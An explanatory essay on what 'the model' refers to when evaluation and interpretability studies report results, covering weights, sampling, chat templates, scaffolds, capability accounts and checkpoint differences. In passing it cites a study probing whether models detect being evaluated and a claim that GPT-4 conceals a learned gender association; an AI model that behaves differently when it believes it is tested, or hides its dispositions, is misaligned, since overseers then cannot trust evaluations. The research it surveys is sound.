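# Weights, function or deployed system: what "the model" means in evaluation and in interpretability

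## From trained weights to a running system

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a score to every possible next piece of text. Developers train the network on a large body of writing, save the resulting numbers, called weights, and run them inside a program that holds conversations, writes code or operates other software. Researchers study these models in two main ways. In a behavioural evaluation, they give the running program a set of tasks and score its output. In interpretability research, they examine the intermediate numbers the network computes and try to work out what they represent. Both groups report their results as facts about "the model", often under the same product name, although they may have run rather different things.

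Both kinds of results exist for Gemma 3 27B-it, a Google model with about 27 billion trained weights that anyone can download. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave it unsolvable number puzzles in eight-turn conversations and rejected every answer. A second language model rated over 70% of these runs at 5 or higher on a 0-to-10 scale of expressed frustration. One reply that scored 6 contained an apology for "absolutely abysmal performance". Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied the network's internals. They condensed three turns of impossible arithmetic and firm rejections into one short prompt, added a vector to the network's internal state, and traced which individual units (neurons) carried the vector's influence forward. Some of those neurons appeared to correspond to apology and distress.

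The neurons may explain the outbursts, but that depends on how much the two set-ups share besides the trained weights. What happens in a conversation depends on much more than those weights.

### The weights and the function they define

A network's weights are the numbers set by training, and a checkpoint is one saved version of them. A single product name can cover several checkpoints. For example, Google released Gemma 3 27B as a pretrained or "base" model, which has only learned to predict text, and as an instruction-tuned model, marked "it", which has had further training, called post-training, to answer as an assistant. Soligo and colleagues used both versions in different parts of their study.

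A file of weights does nothing until a program loads it, and loading it requires choices, such as which numerical precision to use. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an earlier model in the same family. A common 16-bit format produced invalid values partway through the network. A full 32-bit run did not fit into the graphics processor's 80 GB of memory, since the weights alone take up about 108 GB (27 billion numbers at four bytes each). Hollowell therefore used bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which covers a wider range of values but keeps fewer digits of each.

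The weights and the architecture (the fixed recipe of operations that uses them) together define a function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special markers, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Its output is a score for each token in the vocabulary as a candidate to come next. Computing this function once on one sequence is called a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers are called activations.

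Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process their input through a stack of similar layers. At each token position, the network maintains a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) describes this list as a running summary of the information accumulated so far. Each layer uses the list to compute a change, then adds that change to it. Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers, and its residual stream holds 4,608 numbers per position. Within each layer, attention moves information between positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. The neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski traced are units of the MLP. After the last layer, an output step converts the residual stream into the scores.

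This function has no randomness and keeps no memory between sequences, so the same tokens give the same scores, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

### From scores to text

To get text out of the function, something has to choose a token. Write x for the sequence so far and z_v for the score that the network gives to token v. The usual method turns the scores into probabilities and draws at random:

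p_T(v | x) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over every token u in the vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula uses the scores unchanged. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and a higher one spreads it out. As T approaches zero, the draw reduces to picking the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Many programs also discard the least likely tokens before drawing.

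None of these settings is part of the trained weights. Developers often publish recommended values alongside the weights, as Nathan Lambert notes in a lecture (*The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*), but whoever runs the network can choose others.

The program then appends the chosen token to the sequence, runs the network on the longer sequence, and chooses again. It goes on until the network produces a marker that means "stop", or until the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text y, made up of the tokens y_1 to y_n, is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices:

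P_T(y | x) = p_T(y_1 | x) × p_T(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p_T(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_(n−1))

Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so sampling a different token early on can change the rest of the reply. A prompt and a temperature determine a probability distribution over replies, and each reply a user sees is one sample from it.

### The chat template and the system prompt

The function takes a single sequence of tokens. It has no separate input for who is speaking, so a conversation has to become one sequence before the network can process it. The chat template does this by putting fixed markers and labels around each message.

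Suppose a user types "What is the capital of France?", one of the factual questions that Soligo and colleagues used. Gemma 3's template adds markers and labels, so the network receives, in this order: a marker that opens the whole text; a marker that opens a turn; the word "user" and a line break; the question; a marker that closes the turn and a line break; another marker that opens a turn; and the word "model" and a line break. The sequence ends where an answer would begin, and post-training has made an answer the likely continuation. When the network produces the marker that closes a turn, the program stops the generation loop. If the user writes again, the program applies the template to the reply and the new message and submits the whole conversation as one sequence. Other model families use different markers and labels, so the same question becomes a different sequence for each family.

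Base models have not learned this convention. Evaluators traditionally gave them several worked questions and answers followed by a new question, so that continuing the pattern would produce an answer. To compare base and instruction-tuned models, Soligo and colleagues instead supplied the opening of a reply, had both kinds of model continue it, and scored only the continuation. Hollowell wanted to study what pretraining alone had produced, and chose a base model because it has no assistant turn.

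A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's text, often without the user seeing it. Some templates give it a marked block of its own, while Gemma 3's template puts it at the start of the first user turn. Soligo and colleagues used reassuring system prompts to collect calm replies as training data; one prompt began "You're naturally calm and centered when working through problems." The function receives a system prompt as more tokens at the front of the sequence, and any special influence it has comes from training.

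Many recent models can also write out reasoning before they answer, and the operator can often turn this on or off. Soligo and colleagues turned it off where they could. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) turned it on, where available, for the experiments that required generated text.

### The scaffold and the serving software

The scaffold, also called a harness, is the program around the network that builds its input, runs its tool calls and determines when to stop. In the puzzle experiment, it only submitted a puzzle, waited for the reply, sent a rejection, and stopped after the eighth reply.

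A system that uses tools for longer tasks needs a larger scaffold. Lambert describes it as a loop of prompts, tools and context management that runs in a sandbox, a closed environment holding the task's files and tools. The scaffold first adds a description of the available tools to the input. The network then produces text in an agreed format that names a tool and specifies how to use it. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the command and adds the result to the sequence as further tokens, and the network continues from there. The network only produces text, and other software acts on that text to open files or search the web. The whole record of text, tool calls and results from one run is called a trajectory.

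The scaffold also has to handle trajectories longer than the network's maximum input. It may drop the older parts or replace them with a summary. The tokens in a late forward pass can then differ substantially from the full record of the run, so running the network on a saved log of that record may not reproduce the original activations.

The serving software runs beneath the scaffold. It loads the weights onto the hardware, usually applies the template, groups requests from many users to process them together, and runs the sampling loop. vLLM is a widely used open-source example. Researchers who have downloaded the weights can run this software themselves and record whatever the network computes. Those who use a model through a company's interface can set a few options and read the output text, but they typically can't see the activations or any instructions the company has added. Soligo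 and colleagues ran Gemma on their own machines and reached closed models such as Gemini through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to model providers. They caution that two of the closed models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, may have produced hidden reasoning even with the reasoning setting turned off.

Apart from the weights, everything that someone fixes when running a network (precision, template, system prompt, sampling settings, scaffold) is the configuration. The weights and configuration together make up the deployed system, which users and other programs interact with. Writers disagree about which of these to call the "model".

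### From a prompt to a score

A behavioural evaluation runs some version of this stack and turns the resulting text into a number. In a typical prompt from the puzzle experiment, for example, Soligo and colleagues asked the model to make exactly 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without any calculation that passed through 150, and falsely told it that the puzzle had at least one valid solution. They sampled the replies at temperature 1 and answered each with a message such as "No, that's not right." Across this and their other conditions, they collected 4,000 responses from each model.

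The researchers then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 find the most negative quotation in each response and rate it from 0 to 10. Only openly frustrated or distressed language was to count as negative emotion, not long or repeated attempts at the puzzle. As a check, they had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rate 260 of the responses again, and 78% of its ratings fell within one point of the originals. They counted a rating of 5 or more as "high negative emotion" and reported the share of responses that reached it. The 70% in the opening example is such a share, so it depends on the cut-off and the grading model as well as on Gemma.

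Grading can be simpler when a task has a correct answer. The evaluator samples a reply, extracts the answer and compares it with a key. With several samples per problem, the evaluator can also estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An older method, which Lambert describes as the standard for pretrained models, involves no sampling. The evaluator computes the probability of each answer option from the network's scores and compares these probabilities. This method uses the function directly, without the sampling loop, so it is closer to an interpretability experiment than most behavioural work is.

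### Looking inside the network

Interpretability studies often need much less of the stack. Hollowell ran Gemma 2 on 205,200 short stories, each written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to depict one of 171 emotions, and recorded the residual stream. Hollowell averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward, then over all the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the mean over all emotions. This produced one vector per emotion at each layer. Gemma generated no text during the extraction, so Hollowell didn't need to set a temperature or grade replies.

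A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), the probes are logistic regressions that separate pairs of emotions using activations from the 80 layers of LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Heidari and colleagues built a simpler probe from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the paired prompts' last-token activations and scored new prompts along the resulting direction. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, therefore treats a plain probe as descriptive until someone intervenes on what it has found.

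The residual stream is dense, meaning that most of its numbers are active at once, and a concept such as optimism is unlikely to sit in any one of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that addresses this by rewriting a set of activations as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at a time. It then reconstructs the original activations from that list. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it most, so the name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

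In activation patching, researchers replace activations from one run with those from another and observe how the output changes. For example, they might ask a network for the capitals of France and Italy in separate runs, then copy the activations at one layer and position from the France run into the Italy run. If the score for "Paris" rises, the copied activations carried something that affects the answer. This is causal evidence, but only for the inputs and location the researchers tested.

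Steering also changes activations during a run, usually by adding or removing a direction, which can come from a probe. Heidari and colleagues scaled their direction to the average size of the activations at a layer, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added it to the residual stream while the model generated text. The weights stay the same, but the mapping from tokens to scores differs for as long as the researcher adds the vector.

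That last point applies to the two Gemma results. Both studies report using the same instruction-tuned checkpoint. Soligo and colleagues had the network write eight replies without altering its activations, so each later reply followed the network's own earlier failed attempts and apologies. Shabalin and Piotrowski used one condensed prompt and a steering vector, and traced the neurons that responded to that vector. The same neurons may well be active in the long conversations. Recording their activations on the saved transcripts, without steering, would test this directly.

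## Deciding what a claim about "the model" is about

The sentence "Gemma 3 27B-it gets distressed when users reject its answers" could be about the function that Google's weights define, or about how often a particular program built around those weights produces distressed text. A philosopher might read it as a claim about whatever the user was talking to. Each reading has defenders, and different evidence is relevant to each.

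### One system at two levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which researchers can analyse an information-processing system. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures it uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level it does arithmetic, which is why a shopper pays the same total whatever order the items are rung up in. Its algorithm might be to add columns of digits and carry, and its implementation might use gears or transistors.

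For language models, the levels suggest that evaluation describes what a network computes and interpretability describes how it computes it, so both are about the same object. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) takes roughly this view. It places behavioural tests at the computational level and notes that they need no access to a network's internals, so researchers can use them to compare quite different architectures.

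*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) assigns the methods differently. It puts activation patching and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level, alongside recordings from single neurons in the brain. It divides behavioural work between the upper two levels, because behaviour can also be evidence about representations. For example, researchers used GPT-3's ratings of how similar pairs of musical pitches are to infer a spiral-shaped representation of pitch, without examining any activations.

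Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, place interpretability at Marr's level of representations and algorithms, one level higher than Ku and colleagues do. They argue that without interpretability, one can apply Marr's levels to a trained network only trivially, by calling the activations its representations and the forward pass its algorithm. This doesn't explain what the activations represent or what procedure the forward pass carries out. Authors also use the word "algorithm" differently. In an example from Hamrick and Mohamed's *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020), it means the procedure that trains the network.

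Some of this is a dispute over labels, and Ku and colleagues grant that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. But two descriptions at different levels fit together only if they describe the same computation, and Marr's scheme has no rule for choosing inputs that would ensure this. Suppose one engineer finds that a cash register totals groceries correctly, and another opens the case and traces what happens during a refund. They have studied one machine at two levels, but the second engineer hasn't explained the first one's finding, because the register may handle refunds with different parts.

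### One function, many inputs

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, instead identify a language model with the function at its core. They admit that this choice is largely a convention, but defend it by pointing to practice. People say what GPT-4 can do without mentioning the graphics processors it runs on, and evaluators vary prompts and sampling settings while still speaking of one model. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of over 250 studies, likewise say that behavioural research treats the model as a black-box function from input text to probabilities over output text. On this view, evaluation and interpretability query the same function but use different inputs and record different things.

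The position gives "the same model" a precise meaning and explains how two accurate results can appear to conflict. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. On a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Two counting tests could therefore seem to show opposite things about GPT-4's ability to count if one used only round numbers and the other used only the numbers next to them.

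The same happens with attitudes. Ku and colleagues describe a psychological test of implicit bias, adapted for language models, in which the model chooses between "Julia" and "Ben" after reading words such as "home", "management" and "wedding". GPT-4 often paired Julia with home and wedding, and Ben with management. When researchers asked it directly whether women are poor at management, it cautiously advised against stereotyping. Ku and colleagues think the word test reveals an association that the model learned in training to conceal. That may be right, but the same function produced both outputs, and nothing in it makes either one the model's real view.

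The function covers every token sequence up to its maximum length, and nearly all of those sequences are gibberish that no one will ever type. "Gemma expresses distress" therefore has no definite truth value for the function as a whole until we specify which inputs count and how much weight each one gets. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about evaluation in general. Ideally, an evaluation would describe how behaviour is distributed for every possible input, but in practice it summarises behaviour over a chosen set, and a benchmark result holds for a particular distribution of test items. Two studies can therefore test the same function on different inputs and get results that do not bear on each other.

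### Only a running system produces behaviour

One might conclude that behaviour belongs only to systems, because weights in a file do nothing. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan calls the language model the core component of a conversational agent such as ChatGPT or Gemini. On this view, the agent behaves, and the language model is one of its parts.

Evaluation researchers have reached a similar view because scores are unstable. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that a score arises from the entire evaluation system, which includes the dataset, prompting method, sampling settings, software and hardware. According to its abstract, evaluation choices alone can change accuracy by up to 70%. Its summary for lay readers gives a wider range, from near zero to about 90% for the same model, and adds that the ranking of models can reverse. One of these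 choices is the limit on answer length. A reply that is cut off before it reaches its answer will usually fail, even if the network would have gone on to answer correctly, so some very low scores may be due almost entirely to the limit.

*CausalVerify* (2026) goes further and defines its unit of evaluation as the executed workflow. It has language models write causal analyses, runs them, and checks whether they recover an estimate that the benchmark fixed in advance. Across 23 paired problems and nine models, 15.0% of the eligible runs succeeded. When the researchers replaced the model's own study design with a correct one, the figure rose to 51.5%. The problems and models stayed the same, so the difference comes from the design stage. One reservation is that models from the Claude family wrote the reference designs, and two of the nine evaluated models belong to that family. The paper also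 reports the comparison without those two.

These results are good evidence that a score belongs to a whole set-up. They do not establish that the network has no behaviour of its own, because the argument that weights are inert would also count against interpretability, where someone has to load the weights and supply tokens before there are any activations to measure. The position is right that generated text always depends on a rule for choosing tokens, and that a tool call has effects only if some program carries it out.

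What "the model" refers to also affects how to read a comparison between two models. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) frames such a comparison as an experiment in which the choice of model is the treatment, the rater's verdict is the outcome, and the prompt is a confounder, something that can distort the result if it differs between the groups. On this framing, whatever changes along with the model's name is part of the treatment. If one product comes with a long system prompt and a search tool and the other has neither, the experiment measures the effect of swapping products but cannot separate the effect of the weights from the effect of everything else. For agents, the paper lists as an open problem how interventions on individual components, such as tools, affect the final outcome.

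### The entity in the conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the systems people chat with are "quasi-agents", with states he calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and asks what the quasi-agent in a given chat is. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists four candidates from Chalmers's paper: the model itself, such as GPT-4o; the hardware instances that serve it; "virtual instances" of the model spread over several machines; and threads that follow a conversation from machine to machine. Chalmers rejects the abstract model and the hardware, and concludes that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of one conversation.

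His argument against the hardware uses an online shopping cart, an example retold in the forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*. Amazon's software may run a cart on machines around the world, but the shopper deals with one cart that keeps its contents. A chat can move between machines in the same way. The abstract model is an awkward candidate because the same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, and one may be full of apologies while another is a calm explanation of a recipe.

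Not everyone accepts the thread as the unit. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) reviews several alternatives, including Beckmann and Butlin's proposal that the virtual instance ends if the provider switches models mid-conversation, even if the user sees one continuous conversation. Loi also cites work by Douglas and colleagues that distinguishes six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI "self", including around the weights, the character or the whole scaffolded system. Congdon considers the search for a physical location interesting but a dead end.

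A researcher can compare a score with a probe reading without settling this question. As Loi points out, one can establish which technical processes produced a reply without knowing what, or how many, entities were involved. Chalmers's view does help distinguish claims about one conversation from claims about many. A grader's rating of a single response describes one conversation, whereas the finding that over 70% of Gemma's runs reached the cut-off describes a large set of conversations, none of which has such a rate on its own. If the interlocutor is the thread, an evaluation's headline figure describes the weights and configuration that produce interlocutors.

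### What each part of the set-up changes

How far a result about the function carries over to a running system depends on what each part of the configuration does. Write f_W for the function that the weights W define. With a chat template g, a system prompt s and a user's message u, the network receives

x = g(s, u)

and computes f_W(x). Neither g nor s appears inside f_W. Changing the system prompt is therefore the same kind of change as rewording the question, even if its effect on the output is much larger. A probe result from a bare question, without the template, is a genuine result about f_W. It concerns an input that the deployed system never receives.

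Temperature works differently because it is applied only after the network finishes a forward pass. It doesn't change the scores or activations for a given text, but it does change how often each text is sampled. Suppose the reply to some prompt will almost certainly open with either "Yes", which has a score of 2, or "No", which has a score of 0. By the sampling formula, "No" opens about 12% of replies at temperature 1, about 2% at temperature 0.5 and about 27% at temperature 2. Suppose also that a probe gives a reading of 10 on the forward pass after "No" and 0 on the pass after "Yes". These readings are the same at every temperature, but their average over sampled replies is about 1.2 at temperature 1, 0.2 at temperature 0.5 and 2.7 at temperature 2. A researcher who measured only the two fixed texts would see no effect of temperature.

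A scaffold also changes the inputs, since it determines what goes into the context, and it adds computation outside the network. If a program passes a sum to a calculator and pastes in the result, the network's activations can show how it used the result, but not how the sum was calculated. A filter that blocks harmful replies also runs outside the network. It acts after the network has produced a reply, so the activations up to that point are the same whether the user sees the reply or an error message. The whole system's score can therefore change a great deal while every forward pass stays the same.

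### The two quantities

It helps to write down what each kind of study estimates. An evaluation draws a task q from some collection Q, runs the system on it to get a trajectory t, and gives the trajectory a score s(t). Averaged over many runs, the result is an estimate of

S = E[ s(t) ], with q drawn from Q and t drawn from P(t | W, C, q)

where E means the average over these draws and C is the configuration. In the puzzle experiment, Q is the set of puzzles, and C includes Gemma's template, a temperature of 1 and the script of rejections. If s(t) is 1 for a rating of 5 or more and 0 otherwise, S is the rate of high negative emotion.

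An internal study chooses inputs x from some set D, runs the network on them and takes a measurement m(x) on the activations. It estimates

M(D) = E[ m(x) ], with x drawn from D

For Heidari and colleagues' probe, m(x) is the position of the last token's activations along the probe's direction. In an activation-patching study, m(x) might be the change in a token's score caused by the patch. Researchers often write the inputs by hand, so M(D) is then an average over that list, which isn't a sample from any wider population.

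The two quantities look unrelated, but every trajectory contains inputs on which the network ran. Pick the forward pass of interest in each one, for instance the pass that produces the first token of the final reply, and call its input x(t). Drawing tasks from Q and running the system then produces a distribution over inputs, which we can call D_C. The internal average that concerns the same cases as the evaluation is M(D_C). What the internal study has actually estimated is M(D), and for the same weights the difference between them has an upper limit:

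| M(D) − M(D_C) | ≤ R × d(D, D_C)

R is the gap between the largest and smallest values of m. The second factor, d, is half the sum, over all inputs, of the absolute difference between an input's probability under D and its probability under D_C. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no input in common. In the "Yes" and "No" example, R = 10 and raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 gives d ≈ 0.10, so the averages can differ by at most about 1, which is also their actual difference.

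Thus the internal result carries over if the inputs have similar frequencies in both studies, or if the measurement hardly varies between inputs. When the two sets overlap but their frequencies differ, researchers can correct for this by weighting each input by D_C(x) / D(x), provided the internal study included every input that the evaluation can produce. Usually the sets don't overlap. A short handwritten prompt and an eight-turn transcript are different sequences, so d = 1 and any difference between the two results is within the limit. The comparison then assumes that m behaves alike on both sets, which researchers have to test. Measuring on the inputs that arose during the evaluation avoids the problem, because those inputs are a sample from D_C.

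Matching the cases does not show that the two results are related, because S and M(D_C) are both averages. The runs with high readings may not be the runs with high scores. Checking this requires both s(t) and m(x(t)) for each run.

Some claims can be supported without a distribution of inputs. One leaked password is enough to show that a system can be made to leak a password, and Burden and colleagues note that safety evaluators often look for such extreme cases. Internal evidence for a claim like this would come from the run in which the leak occurred, or from very similar runs. An average over ordinary prompts would provide little information about the leak.

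Evaluation does not always use sampled text, and interpretability is not always limited to single forward passes, though researchers often separate the two fields this way. Many of the grammar tests that Chang and Bergen survey compare the probabilities of two sentences that differ in one word, such as "the boy eats" and "the boy eat", and never sample anything. A multiple-choice test that compares the scores for the answer letters needs only one forward pass per question. The "trajectory" is then just the input and its scores, so S has the same form as M(D), and a probe could use the same passes as the test.

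Internal measurements can also depend on text the model generates. Loi describes persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues derived by having a model produce contrasting behaviour, such as flattering and plain replies, and comparing its activations in the two cases. The inputs to this comparison depend on how the model responds, and so on the prompts and sampling settings. When two studies disagree, knowing which inputs each one used is more useful than knowing which field it belongs to.

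### What it takes for a model to be able to do something

Claims about capability fit neither quantity directly. Gemma may be able to write a convincing phishing email even if the deployed system always refuses. Harding and Sharadin offer the most detailed account of such claims. They compare a model to Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may fail in a badly lit room and still have the ability, so his performance on one occasion differs from his competence. A language model's equivalents of the lighting, which they call background conditions, are the tokenizer, the temperature and sampling method, the prompt, and any filters or other software around the function.

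Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners understand "can" too broadly, so that a model can do X if it reliably succeeds at X under some set of background conditions. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply "57" is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. They also cite tests of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. BERT, an earlier language model, scored well on these largely by relying on shortcuts such as shared words. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples in which those shortcuts led to the wrong answer.

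They therefore add a condition. A model can do X if there are background conditions in which, reliably and across many queries, it succeeds whenever it "tries". A model is "trying" to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has any intention. One test is to vary the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the "+" sign. The "57" reply fails the first part of this test. An evaluator following their protocol would run many queries under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that are not attempts, and check whether the success rate among the rest is high under any set.

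The difference from an ordinary score is easy to see if one splits the score up:

P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try) + P(no try) × P(success | no try)

A model that refuses nine requests out of ten and succeeds in 80% of its attempts scores 8%, assuming no accidental successes. For Harding and Sharadin, the figure that matters is 80%. They use this distinction to interpret reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards replies people prefer. They think it mostly makes models less likely to attempt harmful tasks and hardly changes how often their attempts succeed. Giving a model worked examples in the prompt can get it to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it does.

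The account has difficulty with training that works perfectly. If no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, it would be odd to say that the model can still produce it, yet it might be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the account could be amended to count only actions that the model has some real probability of taking.

The account implies that a low score under one prompt is only weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, and that a fair comparison may require a different prompt for each model. This conflicts with a basic idea of benchmarking, which Burden and colleagues describe as keeping test conditions constant so that any remaining differences reflect the systems themselves. Harding and Sharadin reply that the same conditions can hold one model back more than another. The better approach depends on the claim. Someone who wants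 to know what the weights can do should look for each model's best conditions, while a company that will use one fixed prompt for everything has good reason to test with that prompt.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so on this account it produces a new model and does not count as a background condition. However, a skill that appears after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

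It is harder to decide whether a scaffold is part of the model. Harding and Sharadin suggest counting a feature as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every evaluation, and treating a scaffold that chains many model calls together in complex ways as a new model. Suppose a scaffold sends all arithmetic to a calculator. The output changes with the numbers, stays the same when the wording changes, and is always correct, so it passes their test for trying and succeeds every time. If the calculator were only a background condition, the network alone would count as able to multiply ten-digit numbers. Calling the combination a new model avoids this, but the rule is loose enough that two laboratories with different habits could each apply it correctly and use the same product name for different things, so it is safer to name the scaffold in the claim.

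Harding and Sharadin also allow for narrower claims about a particular deployment, in which the evaluator fixes whatever the developer fixes and varies only what users can vary. With a perfect output filter, for example, the deployed system cannot deliver harmful text, but the model keeps its general ability to produce it, much as a vase in thick bubble wrap remains fragile. A developer who reports that the system cannot deliver the text has said nothing about what would happen if someone obtained the weights and ran them without the filter.

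Varying the input cannot separate two abilities that always lead to the same outputs, and for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant. In such cases, Harding and Sharadin say it may be necessary to look inside the model and intervene on its representations to establish what it was doing. For the sentence tests that BERT passed, this might mean checking whether the network tracks logical consequence or only counts shared words. The check would have to use the same background conditions that produced the outputs, because a network that tracks consequence on plain pairs of sentences might still rely on shared words when the same pairs appear inside a long chat prompt.

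## Checking that both studies used the same weights

Hollowell's emotion vectors come from the base version of Gemma 2 27B, while Soligo and colleagues measured distress in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B. Both could be called "Gemma 27B", but the networks belong to different generations, and only the second is post-trained. Even if the two studies had used identical prompts, the vectors would come from a different network than the distressed replies.

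### How one name covers several networks

Some developers publish snapshots from between the base and post-trained checkpoints under the same name. An experiment in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. Laubrock asked open-weight models whether negated statements about geography were true, for example that a city is not in a given country, and trained probes to read the answer from the activations. Laubrock scored both the models' answers and the probes by d′, the distance between the average readings for true and false statements in units of their spread. Zero means no separation, and a negative value means the order is reversed.

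In Apertus 1.5 8B, the probes separated true from false statements perfectly in both the base model and the final one. The final model's answers were also perfect, but the base model's were worse than chance (d′ = −0.88). A researcher who probed the base model and tested the final one would see a match between internal state and behaviour that did not exist in the base model.

The base version of Qwen3 8B, a network of similar size from another developer, answered the same questions perfectly. Researchers who can't examine a closed model sometimes study an open-weight one instead. Such differences are a reason to treat the result as a hypothesis about the closed model.

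Quantisation also changes the weights. It compresses a network by storing each weight in fewer bits, so that the network fits on cheaper hardware. A network with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 14 GB at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to a nearby value that the format allows. This produces new weights W′ and a new function f_W′, but the file usually keeps the old name.

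### What a researcher can verify

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call a model open-weight if its complete weights and tokenizer are available, along with a full description of the architecture and enough code to compute the output probabilities for any input. They define a closed model as a system that accepts text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. That procedure may include several language models, filters and a web search.

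Two laboratories that have downloaded a model's weights can check whether they have the same file by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. The developer can still replace or withdraw the public copy, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded the weights and, if possible, to keep a copy.

With a closed model, outsiders depend on the provider's label to tell whether two studies used the same weights. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote their paper, GPT-4o had three dated versions, and the version behind the plain name could change with each release. They cite a test of how well the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. Scores changed by as much as 60% between versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat that part of the test.

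Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is good enough to show that some system can do a task at all. For evaluations and comparisons that should hold in future, they think it would suffice only in principle, if providers kept fixed versions available and gave credible assurances about them. Outsiders can't study a closed model's mechanisms because they can't see its activations. The company's own researchers can, but readers then have to rely on the company to say which snapshot they examined.

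Many people use open weights through a hosting company, which is a middle case. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, found that scores differed between providers for every open model it tested. It ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, on several models, changing only the provider and averaging four runs. GPQA-Diamond needs hardly any scaffold, which removes a source of variation that reached 15% on a coding benchmark. Given these results, Michaelov and colleagues' claim that hosting services solve the problem of unstable versions seems too optimistic.

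Most of the causes Epoch AI identified had nothing to do with the weights. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty replies, or cut replies off below the length they advertised. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning effort setting when Epoch AI reached it through OpenRouter, so GPT-OSS 120B performed the same at all three levels. Providers served the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this test, which it doesn't normally do, so the gaps partly reflect reliability, but an evaluator might still attribute them to the model.

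A low score is therefore poor evidence that a provider serves a quantised copy. More direct tests exist, but according to Epoch AI they require a correct local installation for comparison, knowledge of the provider's serving software, and control over settings such as the random seed, which not every provider offers. In practice, evaluators try to reproduce a known score and hope that the provider has set up the model correctly.

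### Why temperature zero can give different text

Identical weights can give different replies to the same prompt, even on one's own machine and at temperature zero, where the program always picks the highest-scoring token. Computers round after each operation, so the result of a sum depends on the order in which its terms are added. The scores can therefore vary between runs, which can change which token scores highest.

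Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, the format Hollowell used. Just above 1, bfloat16 numbers are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to about 1.0078 when 1 is added. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a total that rounds back to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added.

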